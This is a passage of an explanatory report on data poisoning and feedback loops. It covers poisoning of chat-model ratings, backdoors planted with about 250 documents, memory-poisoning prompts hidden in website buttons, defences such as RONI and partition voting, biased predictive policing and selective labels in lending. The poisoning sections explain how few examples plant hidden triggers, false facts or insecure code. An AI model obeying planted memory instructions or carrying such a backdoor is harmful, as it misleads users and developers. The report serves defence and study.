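|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal, the "wag" | 5% | 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No effect |
| Insecure program code | – | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would probably release the poisoned version.

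The attack was much less successful at planting false facts when the model was asked open questions, which are closest to how people normally use a chat model. The model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings in its training data were poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but no single user of a large service could supply half its ratings. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than teaching a new fact.

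The researchers repeated the experiment with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reported effects of 11% when the model chose between two answers and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to KTO, though it is far below the 65% in the table. They confirmed that GPT-5 could be prompted into giving a false answer about 43% of the time, but did not train it on the votes. Commercial services may also have safeguards that the researchers could not test. The study shows that votes alone can plant false answers and bad habits in a model, but not whether the attack would work on a real chat service.

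### How many poisoned examples a large model needs

Even on a large service, honest ratings may not outweigh a few hundred malicious ones. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the poisoned ratings all shift the model in one direction, while most honest ratings concern other matters and do not counteract this shift.

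In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, in this case producing gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

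The same held when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning resembles continual learning more closely than pretraining does, because the developer adds a relatively small amount of new data to an existing model.

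A safety rule set as a percentage can therefore be misleading. If a provider allows each source to supply up to 0.1% of a million training examples, one source can supply 1,000. Legitimate mail dilutes the attack on SpamBayes because everyday words keep appearing in it. But a rare trigger phrase may appear nowhere in the clean data, so little counteracts what the model learns about it.

Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

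### Planted memories in 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft reported in *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* that companies had hidden instructions behind buttons on their websites to manipulate AI assistants already in use. When a user clicked a button, the assistant received a prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, over a period that Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) gives as 60 days.

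These prompts target an assistant's memory and leave its weights unchanged. They normally affect only the user who clicked, whereas a poisoned model update affects everyone who uses the model. If a company's employees share an assistant with a common memory, one click could influence the answers they all get. Microsoft's figures count attempts and do not show how often an assistant stored the instruction or changed its recommendations.

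Criminals do not seem to use memory poisoning widely yet. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that demonstrations of it come mainly from researchers. One of their attacks, MINJA, uses only ordinary queries. It planted false entries in over 95% of attempts and achieved its aim in over 70%. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that a later paper described the test conditions as idealised.

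Some opponents of AI are also trying to corrupt the public data that future models will learn from. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes commercial models as hard to poison this way, because companies filter and review their data. None of these reports documents an attacker who changed the weights of a deployed model.

### Attacks on one group

An attacker may want a system to make more mistakes about a particular group of people. The SpamBayes formula shows why a small group can be an easy target. If a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a common English word appears in 50 of the spam messages and 500 of the legitimate ones, the word's score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09. A word from a language that few employees use might appear in 1 spam message and 10 legitimate ones, which gives it the same score.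 An attacker needs 500 messages containing the English word to raise its score to 0.5, but only about 9 containing the other word to do the same.

If speakers of that language send 2% of the legitimate mail and the filter starts to misfile half of their messages, the overall error rate for legitimate mail rises by only one percentage point. Nelson and colleagues tested attacks on single messages, not on groups, but an attacker who can guess the words in one message could also guess the vocabulary of a group.

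False labels can have the same effect in systems that evaluate people directly. If a CV-ranking system learns from recruiters' assessments, a recruiter could repeatedly mark qualified applicants over 50 as unsuitable. A defence that screens only for signs of malice would miss a recruiter who does this out of prejudice.

### Provenance, identity and limits on each user

A provider has to know where each training example came from to trace poisoned data. A provenance record contains the source, the time and the version of the system in use. According to TechRadar, the security company Forcepoint proposes a similar record for assistants, which would store every memory with its origin and a risk score, and ask the user to confirm any that contradicted an earlier one. Provenance helps a provider remove a bad source's data later, but data from a known source can still be malicious. The SpamBayes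 attack, for instance, used the ordinary channel and correct labels.

Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive to create, and a limit on contributions makes each account less useful to an attacker. If an attack needs n examples and each account may supply up to c, the attacker needs at least n / c accounts. With a limit of five ratings per account, the 200 poisoned ratings used by Hillel and colleagues would require 40 accounts. The limit should cover the whole period the provider keeps the data. If it allowed five ratings per account each month, four accounts could supply 240 in a year.

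Both measures can exclude honest people. Some may be unable or afraid to prove their identity. Users for whom the system works badly have the most errors to report, so a limit on contributions affects them more than others.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for unusual patterns in feedback, such as ratings that arrive at fixed intervals or a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. A patient attacker can avoid these patterns by spreading ratings over more time and accounts. Honest feedback can also arrive in bursts. If an update makes a speech system worse at understanding a regional accent, many people in that region may complain on the same day.

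### Rejecting data that harm a reference set

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each new message, RONI trains a small filter with and without the message and compares how many messages in a reference set each version classifies correctly. If including the new message lowers that number too much, RONI excludes it from the training data.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI in what they called a preliminary experiment, using training sets of 20 messages and reference sets of 50 and averaging the results over five random draws. Each attack message full of ordinary words reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two values therefore caught every such attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

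RONI failed against the attack on a single message because the attack affected future mail that was not in the reference set. RONI can miss damage to small groups for the same reason. Half of the 50 reference messages were legitimate, so a group that sent 4% of the legitimate mail would have only one message in the set on average. The provider needs enough reference examples from each group and a separate limit on the damage to each. A reference set of mostly majority cases could also lead RONI to reject honest minority data, if learning from that data slightly lowered accuracy for the majority.

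A backdoor would also pass unless the reference set contained the trigger. Providers of large models cannot afford to retrain them for every new example. They could test data in batches instead, but a few poisoned examples might go unnoticed in a batch that was useful overall.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to fit the scores of its current training mail. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail.

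### Outlier filters and honest minority data

Another common defence is to discard data that look unusual. This can remove crudely poisoned data, but it may also remove legitimate data from a minority.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. A system measures one feature of each record. For the majority, 95% of the records, the feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the remaining 5%, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is again 1. For all records together, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is

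√(1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 3²) ≈ 1.19

A filter that discards every record more than 2.5 standard deviations from the overall mean removes everything above about 3.1 or below about −2.8. It discards about 0.3% of the majority's records and 45% of the minority's, even though none of the data is poisoned. The next version of the system then learns from a dataset that contains little more than half of the minority's records. If it makes more errors on these people as a result, a filter that compares new labels with the system's own predictions may rate their corrections as even more unusual.

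The provider could instead compare each record with others from the same group. In this example, the filter would then discard about 1.2% of each group's records. But this requires data on group membership, which the provider may not have or may not be allowed to use. Attackers could also exploit this comparison by presenting poisoned records as belonging to a minority. In a dataset of 10,000 records, 50 poisoned ones make up 0.5%. If they are added to a minority with 500 honest records, they make up 9% of that group's data and can shift its average considerably.

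A safer procedure is to set suspicious records aside for human review and to track how many the filter rejects from each group. Review takes time, and the reviewers have to know enough about the minority to recognise genuine data. A filter that removes nothing from small groups would leave them exposed to the easy attacks described above, so the provider has to weigh the harm of rejecting genuine data against the harm of admitting poisoned data for each group.

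### Training on separate partitions and voting

One defence gives a mathematical guarantee. The provider divides the training data into partitions, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every answer. If a fixed rule assigns each example to a partition based only on that example, an added example can affect only one model and change at most one vote.

Let n_A be the number of votes for the winning answer and n_B the number for the runner-up. Changing one vote can reduce the winner's lead by two at most. The answer therefore stays the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is no larger than

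r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − 1) / 2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If 50 models vote 38 to 12, then r = ⌊25 / 2⌋ = 12. Twelve poisoned examples could reduce the lead to 26 against 24, and a thirteenth could produce a tie. This certified bound holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the examples.

The provider can make the bound much more useful by putting all data from one account into the same partition. Then r is a number of accounts, so the vote in the example withstands 12 malicious accounts even if each submits thousands of ratings. Identity checks strengthen this guarantee by making it harder for an attacker to obtain more than 12 accounts.

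The bound applies to each answer separately and offers little protection where the vote is close, which is more likely for unusual cases. It also requires many partitions. To withstand 100 poisoned ratings from separate accounts, the winning answer needs a lead of at least 201 votes, so the provider needs at least 201 models. With 10,000 ratings, each model would learn from about 50. A group that supplied 2% of the ratings would have about one in each partition, so the models could learn very little about it. The loss of accuracy may then matter more to that group than the poisoning the bound guards against.

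Training hundreds of large language models this way would be very expensive, and free-form answers are hard to count as votes. The guarantee also assumes that the models stay independent. If they all start from the same poisoned model, or learn from labels that the combined system produced, one successful attack can affect every model.

### Holding back updates and restoring a clean version

A provider can also look for attacks by measuring how much each new batch of data changes the model. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) analyse methods that penalise changes to the model's earlier parameters, much like Elastic Weight Consolidation. If the penalty is very high, the model ignores the new batch. Hu and Duan ask when such methods can guarantee that the model's avoidable error shrinks as more batches arrive.

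| Attack | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| A fixed share of all batches, pushing the data in a chosen direction | None |
| A fixed share of all batches, with unlimited random noise | None |
| A fixed share of all batches, with limited random noise | Yes, with a defence that makes the model less sensitive to the noise |
| A limited number of batches, with changes of any size | Yes, if the system detects and rejects them |

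The first row matters most for systems that learn from users. Poisoned data that arrives regularly and shifts the overall data can be statistically indistinguishable from real change in the world. Hu and Duan prove that in some cases no method of this type can guarantee success, though this does not mean that every such attack succeeds.

Even rare attacks are hard to detect. A large change to the model may mean that the latest batch is poisoned, or that a clean batch is correcting damage from earlier ones. Hu and Duan compare the last two updates in a way that cancels out the effect of earlier ones, so the system can tell whether the problem lies in those two batches. Their method assumes that the best parameters for different batches are fairly close together. After sudden concept drift, honest batches could look like attacks, and a system that rejected them would keep giving outdated answers.

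If the provider holds new data for 30 days before training on them, it has more time to investigate and can delete contributions from accounts that turn out to be fake. But a spam filter that is always a month behind will miss new kinds of spam, and a delay does not help against poisoned data that nobody notices until someone uses the trigger.

When an attack succeeds, the provider has to find the first affected version. If the poisoning began in March and the provider discovers it in June, the April and May versions are contaminated too, and the last safe one may date from February. The provider also has to remove the poisoned data, or the next retraining will bring the problem back. It can then retrain the February version on the data collected since, if its records show which of those data are clean. Continuing to train the current version on clean data instead is risky, because in the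 experiments by Souly and colleagues the backdoor faded slowly and at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

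## Predictive policing: data shaped by earlier patrols

Training data can become misleading even when nobody tampers with them. Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police forces use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. The software learns from police records, which contain crimes that victims and witnesses report and crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they patrol, so forecasts and patrols can form the feedback loop mentioned earlier.

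Several simulations show how this loop can form, and a simple mathematical model shows how to correct it under certain assumptions. There is much less evidence from real policing. A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no sign of racially biased arrests, but the software in that trial learned from reported crimes, which patrols influence much less. In the EU, software that makes predictions only about places will probably fall outside both the AI Act's ban on crime prediction and its rules for high-risk systems.

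### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest US vendors, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the predicted crime rate in one area at time t:

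λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier recorded crimes in the area. Each recorded crime initially raises the prediction by θω, an effect that fades at a speed set by ω. The formula does not account for what led the police to record each crime.

Nobody has a complete list of a city's drug crimes, so Lum and Isaac estimated drug use from a 2011 national health survey and a simulated population with the same demographics as Oakland. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and varied mainly with population density. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city.

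Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have selected each area for extra policing. Compared with white people, it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. PredPol has argued that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", as The Markup (2021) reports. The Oakland results contradict this, because where people live can be a proxy for race.

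To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. Over the year, the gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest kept growing.

The drug-use estimates may be inaccurate, because a national survey may not fit Oakland and some people hide their drug use. Lum and Isaac reply that people have even more reason to hide it from the police. The estimates also place drug crimes at people's homes. In its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) defends this by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing, and that dealing is less likely to happen near home. HRDAG is right that the feedback result does not depend on these estimates, but the result does depend on the assumed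 20%.

The study also did not use any predictions that PredPol had made for a police force, as The Markup points out. The study therefore shows what could happen if a force trained such software on drug arrests, but not how often forces do so.

### Why the records do not correct themselves

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to two districts, A and B, and one officer. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to each district's recorded incidents. If the officer discovers a crime there, the district gets one more record. This is called an urn model because it works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

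Assume that both districts have the same amount of crime, but A holds 60 of the 100 recorded incidents. The officer goes to A with a probability of 60%, so the next discovery also comes from A with a probability of 60%. A's expected share after that discovery is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 60%

The same calculation applies to every later discovery, so the expected share stays at 60% rather than moving towards the correct value of 50%.

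A's actual share of the records varies by chance, but less and less as records accumulate. Ensign and colleagues show that it eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, here Beta(60, 40), which has a mean of 60% and a 95% range of about 50% to 69%. With only 6 records from A and 4 from B at the start, the range would be about 30% to 86%, so a few lucky early discoveries could influence patrols permanently. If the officer instead tossed a coin each day to choose the district, the old imbalance would fade. After 900 further discoveries, A would have about 510 of 1,000 records, or 51%.

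The outcome is more extreme if the crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. With the records still at 60 to 40, each patrol adds on average 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 records to A and 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044 to B. A then receives 57.7% of the new records, which is less than its existing 60%, so its share falls. This happens at every split, because B's share of the new records is always slightly higher than its share of the old ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100%, although only 52.4% of the crime happens there.

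But this can take extremely long. Ignoring chance, the numbers of records n_A and n_B in this example follow

n_B / 40 = (n_A / 60)^(λ_B / λ_A)

where λ_A and λ_B are the two discovery rates. B would catch up with A after about 6,900 records, which takes roughly 65,000 patrols, and would need more than 100 trillion records to reach a share of 90%. If crime were twice as common in B as in A, B would reach 90% after about 8,100 records. A small difference in crime is therefore unlikely to produce extreme patrols within a realistic time in this version of the model. Software that drops old records can react much faster, because each new record then makes up a larger part of the total.

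Ensign and colleagues added such forgetting when they applied the model to Lum and Isaac's data. The two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but in the simulation that district ended up with nearly all of them. Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of policing with PredPol's algorithm 300 times. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct ratio.

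### Discarding some of the discoveries

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to leave some discoveries out of the training data. The software keeps a discovery only with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to the other district. If p is the chance of patrolling A, the expected number of records each patrol adds is

- for A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)
- for B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

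Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p), so the new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B wherever the patrols go. In the example with equal crime and a 10% chance of discovery, each district gains 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.024 records per patrol, and A's share gradually falls from 60% to 50%. With rates of 10% and 11%, B's share converges to the correct 52.4%. The forecasting software ignores some of the crimes the police discover, but the police still deal with all of them.

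A force can also keep every discovery and weight it by 1 divided by the chance that a patrol was sent to that area. A discovery in A, where the chance is 0.6, would count as about 1.7 records, and one in B, where it is 0.4, would count as 2.5. Statisticians weight survey answers in a similar way when some people were more likely than others to be in the sample.

In tests on the Oakland data, the corrected urn model converged to the estimated crime rates. PredPol's predictions remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. A police force could filter the data without access to the vendor's program.

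The correction wastes a lot of data when patrols are very uneven. If 90% of patrols go to A and the crime rates are equal, the software discards 82% of all discoveries. If no patrols go to B, there are no discoveries from B to keep, and the correction cannot work. A force that always patrols the areas with the highest predicted crime would therefore have to send some patrols elsewhere at random, much as a lender can approve a few doubtful loans to learn how they turn out.

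The model mainly assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If both districts have the same amount of crime but officers notice twice as much in A, the corrected records converge to placing two thirds of crime in A. The model also assumes that crime rates are constant, so patrols do not deter anyone, and it ignores differences between types of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might not work when the records do not follow the true crime rates.

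### Reports from the public

Residents can report crimes in a district that no officer has visited, which weakens the loop. If reported and discovered incidents count equally and both follow the true crime rates, A's share s settles where

s = (1 + s)λ_A / [(1 + s)λ_A + (2 − s)λ_B]

With equal crime rates, B's share settles at 50%, so the reports eventually remove the false 60% without any correction. With rates of 10% and 11%, B's share settles at 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4% but far below 100%. The error grows if the crime rates differ more or if discoveries count for more than reports.

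Ensign and colleagues recommend filtering only the discoveries and reweighting the reports so that the two sources combine correctly. To do this, the police have to record how they learned of each incident.

Reports help only as far as they reflect actual crime. If both districts have the same amount of crime but residents of A report it twice as often, A's share settles at two thirds. Surveys by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) have found that some people do not report burglaries because they expect the police to do nothing. Where residents have lost trust in the police, the records may therefore contain too few reports from residents and too many crimes that officers discovered themselves.

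### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulations

In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), FRA simulated the effects of reporting, detection and the choice of algorithm in invented cities. It assumed that only a third of crimes are recorded and that a police visit makes detection five times as likely.

The first simulation had two districts with equal crime. The first district started with 20% of the patrols and the second with 80%. When patrols followed the recorded crimes, the split stayed the same, as in the urn model. FRA then used naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, and after about 40 weeks all patrols went to the second district. Even when both districts started with equal patrols, naive Bayes amplified random differences in the data until one district received every patrol. This took between 75 and more than 400 weeks, and over ten runs each district ended up with all the patrols five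 times.

Equal reporting rates in both districts made such loops less likely. But when crime rates were nearly equal and residents of one district reported crime more than twice as often, most patrols went to the district with less crime. When nobody reported anything, all patrols could end up where crime was easier to see, even if there was less of it. In a real city, police could concentrate on streets with open drug dealing and pay little attention to fraud.

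The second simulation used an earthquake-based model like PredPol's in a city of 25 districts, and sent most patrols to the districts with the highest predictions. Every district had the same amount of crime, but the historical records showed about 50% more in five of them. After a simulated year, the predictions for those five had risen and the others had fallen. FRA also ran the simulation with historical records that matched the true crime rates, and the predictions still eventually exaggerated crime in the districts with the most crime. Cleaning the historical data before release is therefore not enough, because the patrols distort the new data.

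FRA had some success with regularisation, a mathematical restriction that keeps predictions from becoming too extreme. But if the restriction is too strong, the forecasts become nearly the same everywhere and lose their value. FRA recommends combining regularisation with higher reporting rates and with filtering like that of Ensign and colleagues.

FRA's software controlled all patrols automatically, while in real forces people usually decide where officers go. An experienced commander would be unlikely to send every patrol to one district. But FRA also warns that officers may trust predictions too much, or see them as confirming their prejudices, so human decisions do not necessarily stop the feedback loop.

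### The randomised trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses arrests from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. The maps were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars. An algorithm selected the areas on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the others. The officers did not know which method had been used.

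The table adds up the published figures for the three divisions. It includes only arrests of Black, Latino and white people, and adjusts for one division having fewer days with the algorithm.

| | Analyst's maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| – Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| – Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| – White | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests in the target areas | 169 | 326 |
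| – Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| – Latino | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| – White | 11.8% | 9.8% |

Across the divisions as a whole, each group made up almost the same share of arrests under both methods. This is fairly strong evidence that the algorithm did not quickly change whom the police arrested. In the target areas, arrests nearly doubled when police used the algorithm's maps. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of crimes reported in the areas it chose. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and did not change significantly in the other two.

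The Black share of arrests in the target areas was about seven percentage points higher with the algorithm. A test comparing the groups within each division found no significant difference, but there were too few arrests to rule out a real increase. The number of Black people arrested in the target areas rose from 82 to 182, while the number in the divisions as a whole fell slightly. A resident of a target area could therefore have noticed many more arrests even though the overall shares hardly changed.

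The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it cannot show whether both led to biased policing. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that arrest counts leave out stops and searches that end without an arrest. Brantingham and Mohler, two of the paper's three authors, disclose that they are co-founders and directors of PredPol. Their roles in the company are a reason to want independent trials, though the random choice of maps and the published counts let others check the main result.

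The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts worked in the same divisions on alternating days, so any records distorted by one day's patrols could later influence both methods. The longest test lasted 239 days (about 34 weeks), but the loops in FRA's first simulation took at least 40 weeks to form fully. A better test would assign whole districts to different methods for several years and compare their police records with surveys of crime victims.

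The Los Angeles results are nevertheless compatible with the Oakland simulation. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts, partly because insurers require it, while drug crimes enter the records mostly through police work. The model of Ensign and colleagues predicts a much weaker feedback loop for data from victims' reports. Brantingham and colleagues themselves think pessimism is justified if software learns from arrests or from crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. The simulations show the conditions under which a loop can form, and the trial shows how one system affected arrests over a few months, but neither measures how common such loops are in police forces today.

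### Whether the AI Act covers place-based predictions

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits systems that rely solely on profiling or on a person's traits and characteristics to predict whether that person will commit a crime. In its guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission gives the example of police software that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Such software counts as high-risk if police use it to assess a person's risk of offending.

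According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines generally exclude from the ban predictions about where crime is likely, unless someone uses the location data to profile a person.

Such forecasts will probably not be high-risk either. Annex III covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give burglary forecasts for a neighbourhood as an example of what Annex III does not cover. They also exclude systems that give neighbourhoods a crime score without profiling individuals. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts, but their reading fits the wording of Annex III, which refers to risks to or from natural persons.

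Providers of purely place-based tools would therefore not have to meet the Act's duty to deal with feedback loops, which applies only to high-risk systems. FRA noticed this gap in the proposed law in 2022. The gap could apply to CAS, which FRA describes as in use across the Netherlands at the time. CAS divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and rates the risk of crime in each. Police may stop a square's residents more often because of its rating, even though the software has not assessed any of them individually.

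EU data protection law may not fill the gap. FRA points out that the directive on police data may not apply to place-based systems, because they usually work with aggregated statistics rather than personal data. The directive's restrictions on automated decisions would probably not apply either if officers make the final decision about patrols.

Different legal rules apply if the police use a neighbourhood's rating to assess someone who lives there. A system that gave residents a personal risk score based only on their address and similar characteristics would probably be illegal. If the score also relied on verifiable facts linking the person to a crime, the system could be legal but high-risk, and its provider would then have to address feedback loops.

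## Credit decisions: learning only from approved or reviewed cases

A lender's approvals determine which repayments it observes, just as patrols determine which crimes officers discover. The lender's problem is worse in one respect, because nobody can report that a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, whereas residents can report a crime in a district without patrols. With such selective labels, a model can keep rejecting good borrowers however often the lender retrains it.

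A lender can break this loop by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. A few hundred loans can be enough to correct a large error, but some of the borrowers will default, and similar applicants will get different answers. Compliance checks have a similar gap when staff review every case the software flags but few of the cases it clears. In a simulation from October 2026, software that adapted to such feedback often stopped flagging the cases it was meant to catch. Testing the software on fully labelled past cases prevented this.

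### An error that retraining cannot correct

*Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how many outcomes can be missing, using public data from 2012 on LendingClub, a US lending platform. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. None of the 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660 led to a loan, so the data contain no repayment outcomes for this 46% of applications. More years of lending under the same policy would not fill the gap.

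Suppose a lender needs at least 70% of its borrowers to repay. Its model estimates a 60% repayment rate for a group of 10,000 applicants, but the true rate is 80%. The lender approves nobody in the group, so it gets no repayment data that could raise the estimate, and 8,000 people who would have repaid get no loan. If the estimate is instead 80% and the true rate is 60%, the lender grants the loans, sees 40% of them default and lowers the estimate. The errors that remain after years of retraining therefore tend to be wrongful rejections.

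Now suppose the lender approves a random 2% of the group. It gets 200 outcomes, and if 160 borrowers repay, the estimated repayment rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. The whole interval lies above 70%, so the lender has good reason to start lending to the group. It has to choose the 200 at random, because if loan officers picked the most promising applicants, the estimate would be too high for the rest of the group.

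The lender needs more loans to detect a smaller error. If the true rate were 72%, it would need about 1,900 outcomes to show that the rate was above 70%. It would also have to wait for borrowers to repay or default, and the economy may have changed by then.

### Why fixed thresholds can get stuck

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied this problem mathematically. They measure how well a lending policy π performs by its average profit per applicant:

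u(π) = E[π(x) · (P(Y = 1 | x) − c)]

Here π(x) is the chance that the lender approves an applicant with characteristics x, P(Y = 1 | x) is the chance that this applicant repays, and c is the repayment rate the lender needs. With c = 0.7, a repaid loan earns 0.3 units and a default costs 0.7. A lender that knew everyone's true chance of repayment would do best with a fixed threshold, approving all applicants whose chance is at least 70% and rejecting the rest.

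Real lenders have to estimate these chances from the loans they have granted. If the first policy rejects some applicants who meet the 70% requirement, a model that keeps rejecting them can fit the data as well as one that accepts them. Training may then settle on the wrong model, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that collecting more data under the same policy does not rule this out.

Retraining does not necessarily help either. Some learning methods change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data, so a lender's model that starts out too strict will stay that way if all its borrowers repay as predicted. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender who starts too strict cannot reach the best policy if its updates never approve a kind of applicant it used to reject.

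The proof does not cover every lender, since a model can extrapolate from approved applicants to those just below the threshold and may predict their repayment correctly. To test how well this works, the researchers simulated a new bank using data on FICO scores, the most common US credit scores. The bank first lent only to applicants above a starting threshold, then fitted a standard statistical model to their repayments and used its predictions to decide later loans. When the starting threshold was 650 or higher, these later decisions were almost worthless, however much data the bank had collected. Lower starting thresholds could lead to decisions close to the best possible.

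The very strict starting scores also led to equal approval rates for Black and white applicants, so a fairness check that compared only approval rates would have passed a policy that was useless for lending.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which training on approved cases makes a model more extreme. After the first round, the decision-maker observes only people with one characteristic, all of whom have a good outcome. Because the data contain no bad outcomes to limit the model's confidence, training raises its parameter to the highest value allowed.

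### Policies that explore

Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy "exploring" if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. They prove that with enough data from an exploring policy, a lender can get as close as it likes to the best policy. The chance of approval can be small, and the lender does not have to choose at random. It could, for example, approve every fiftieth applicant it would otherwise reject.

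The lender then has to weight the outcomes the same way as the crime records in the previous section. If it approves everyone above the threshold and 2% of those below it, each outcome from below the threshold counts 50 times. This removes the bias but makes the estimates unstable, because a single default in that group can shift them considerably.

In one version, which the researchers call semi-logistic, the lender approves everyone the model expects to be worth lending to. Below that line, the chance of approval is

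σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the applicant's score and the line is at s = 0. An applicant just below the line has a chance of almost 50%, one at −2 has about 12%, and one at −4 has about 2%. Most of the exploration therefore happens where the model's verdict is least certain, though near the line it is far more generous than the 2% in the earlier example.

The researchers compared exploring policies with fixed thresholds in two invented settings. In the first, the chance of a good outcome rose steadily with the score. The exploring policies found the right cut-off, while the fixed thresholds stayed at a wrong one. In the second, two separate ranges of scores were worth approving, and the fixed thresholds settled on a cut-off that left out one of them.

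The third experiment used real records of criminal defendants in Florida rather than borrowers. The policies decided whom to release, and the outcome was rearrest within two years. The fixed thresholds did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had overtaken them in total benefit, even counting the early losses. The exploring policies also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants. The researchers treated the records as complete, although the records probably suffer from selective labels too. The evidence from lending is therefore limited to the FICO simulation, which tested fixed thresholds but not exploration.

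In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested exploration on three real datasets and found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Correcting the model for every group takes more data than diagnosing the loop, so a lender that finds a problem may need to explore more.

### What rejected applications can and cannot add

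Many lenders try to use the application forms of people they reject. In reject inference, a lender guesses whether rejected applicants would have repaid and adds these guesses to the training data. The simplest method uses the current model to make these guesses. For the group in the earlier example, that model would produce 10,000 guesses based on its wrong estimate of 60%, and the next version would learn the same error.

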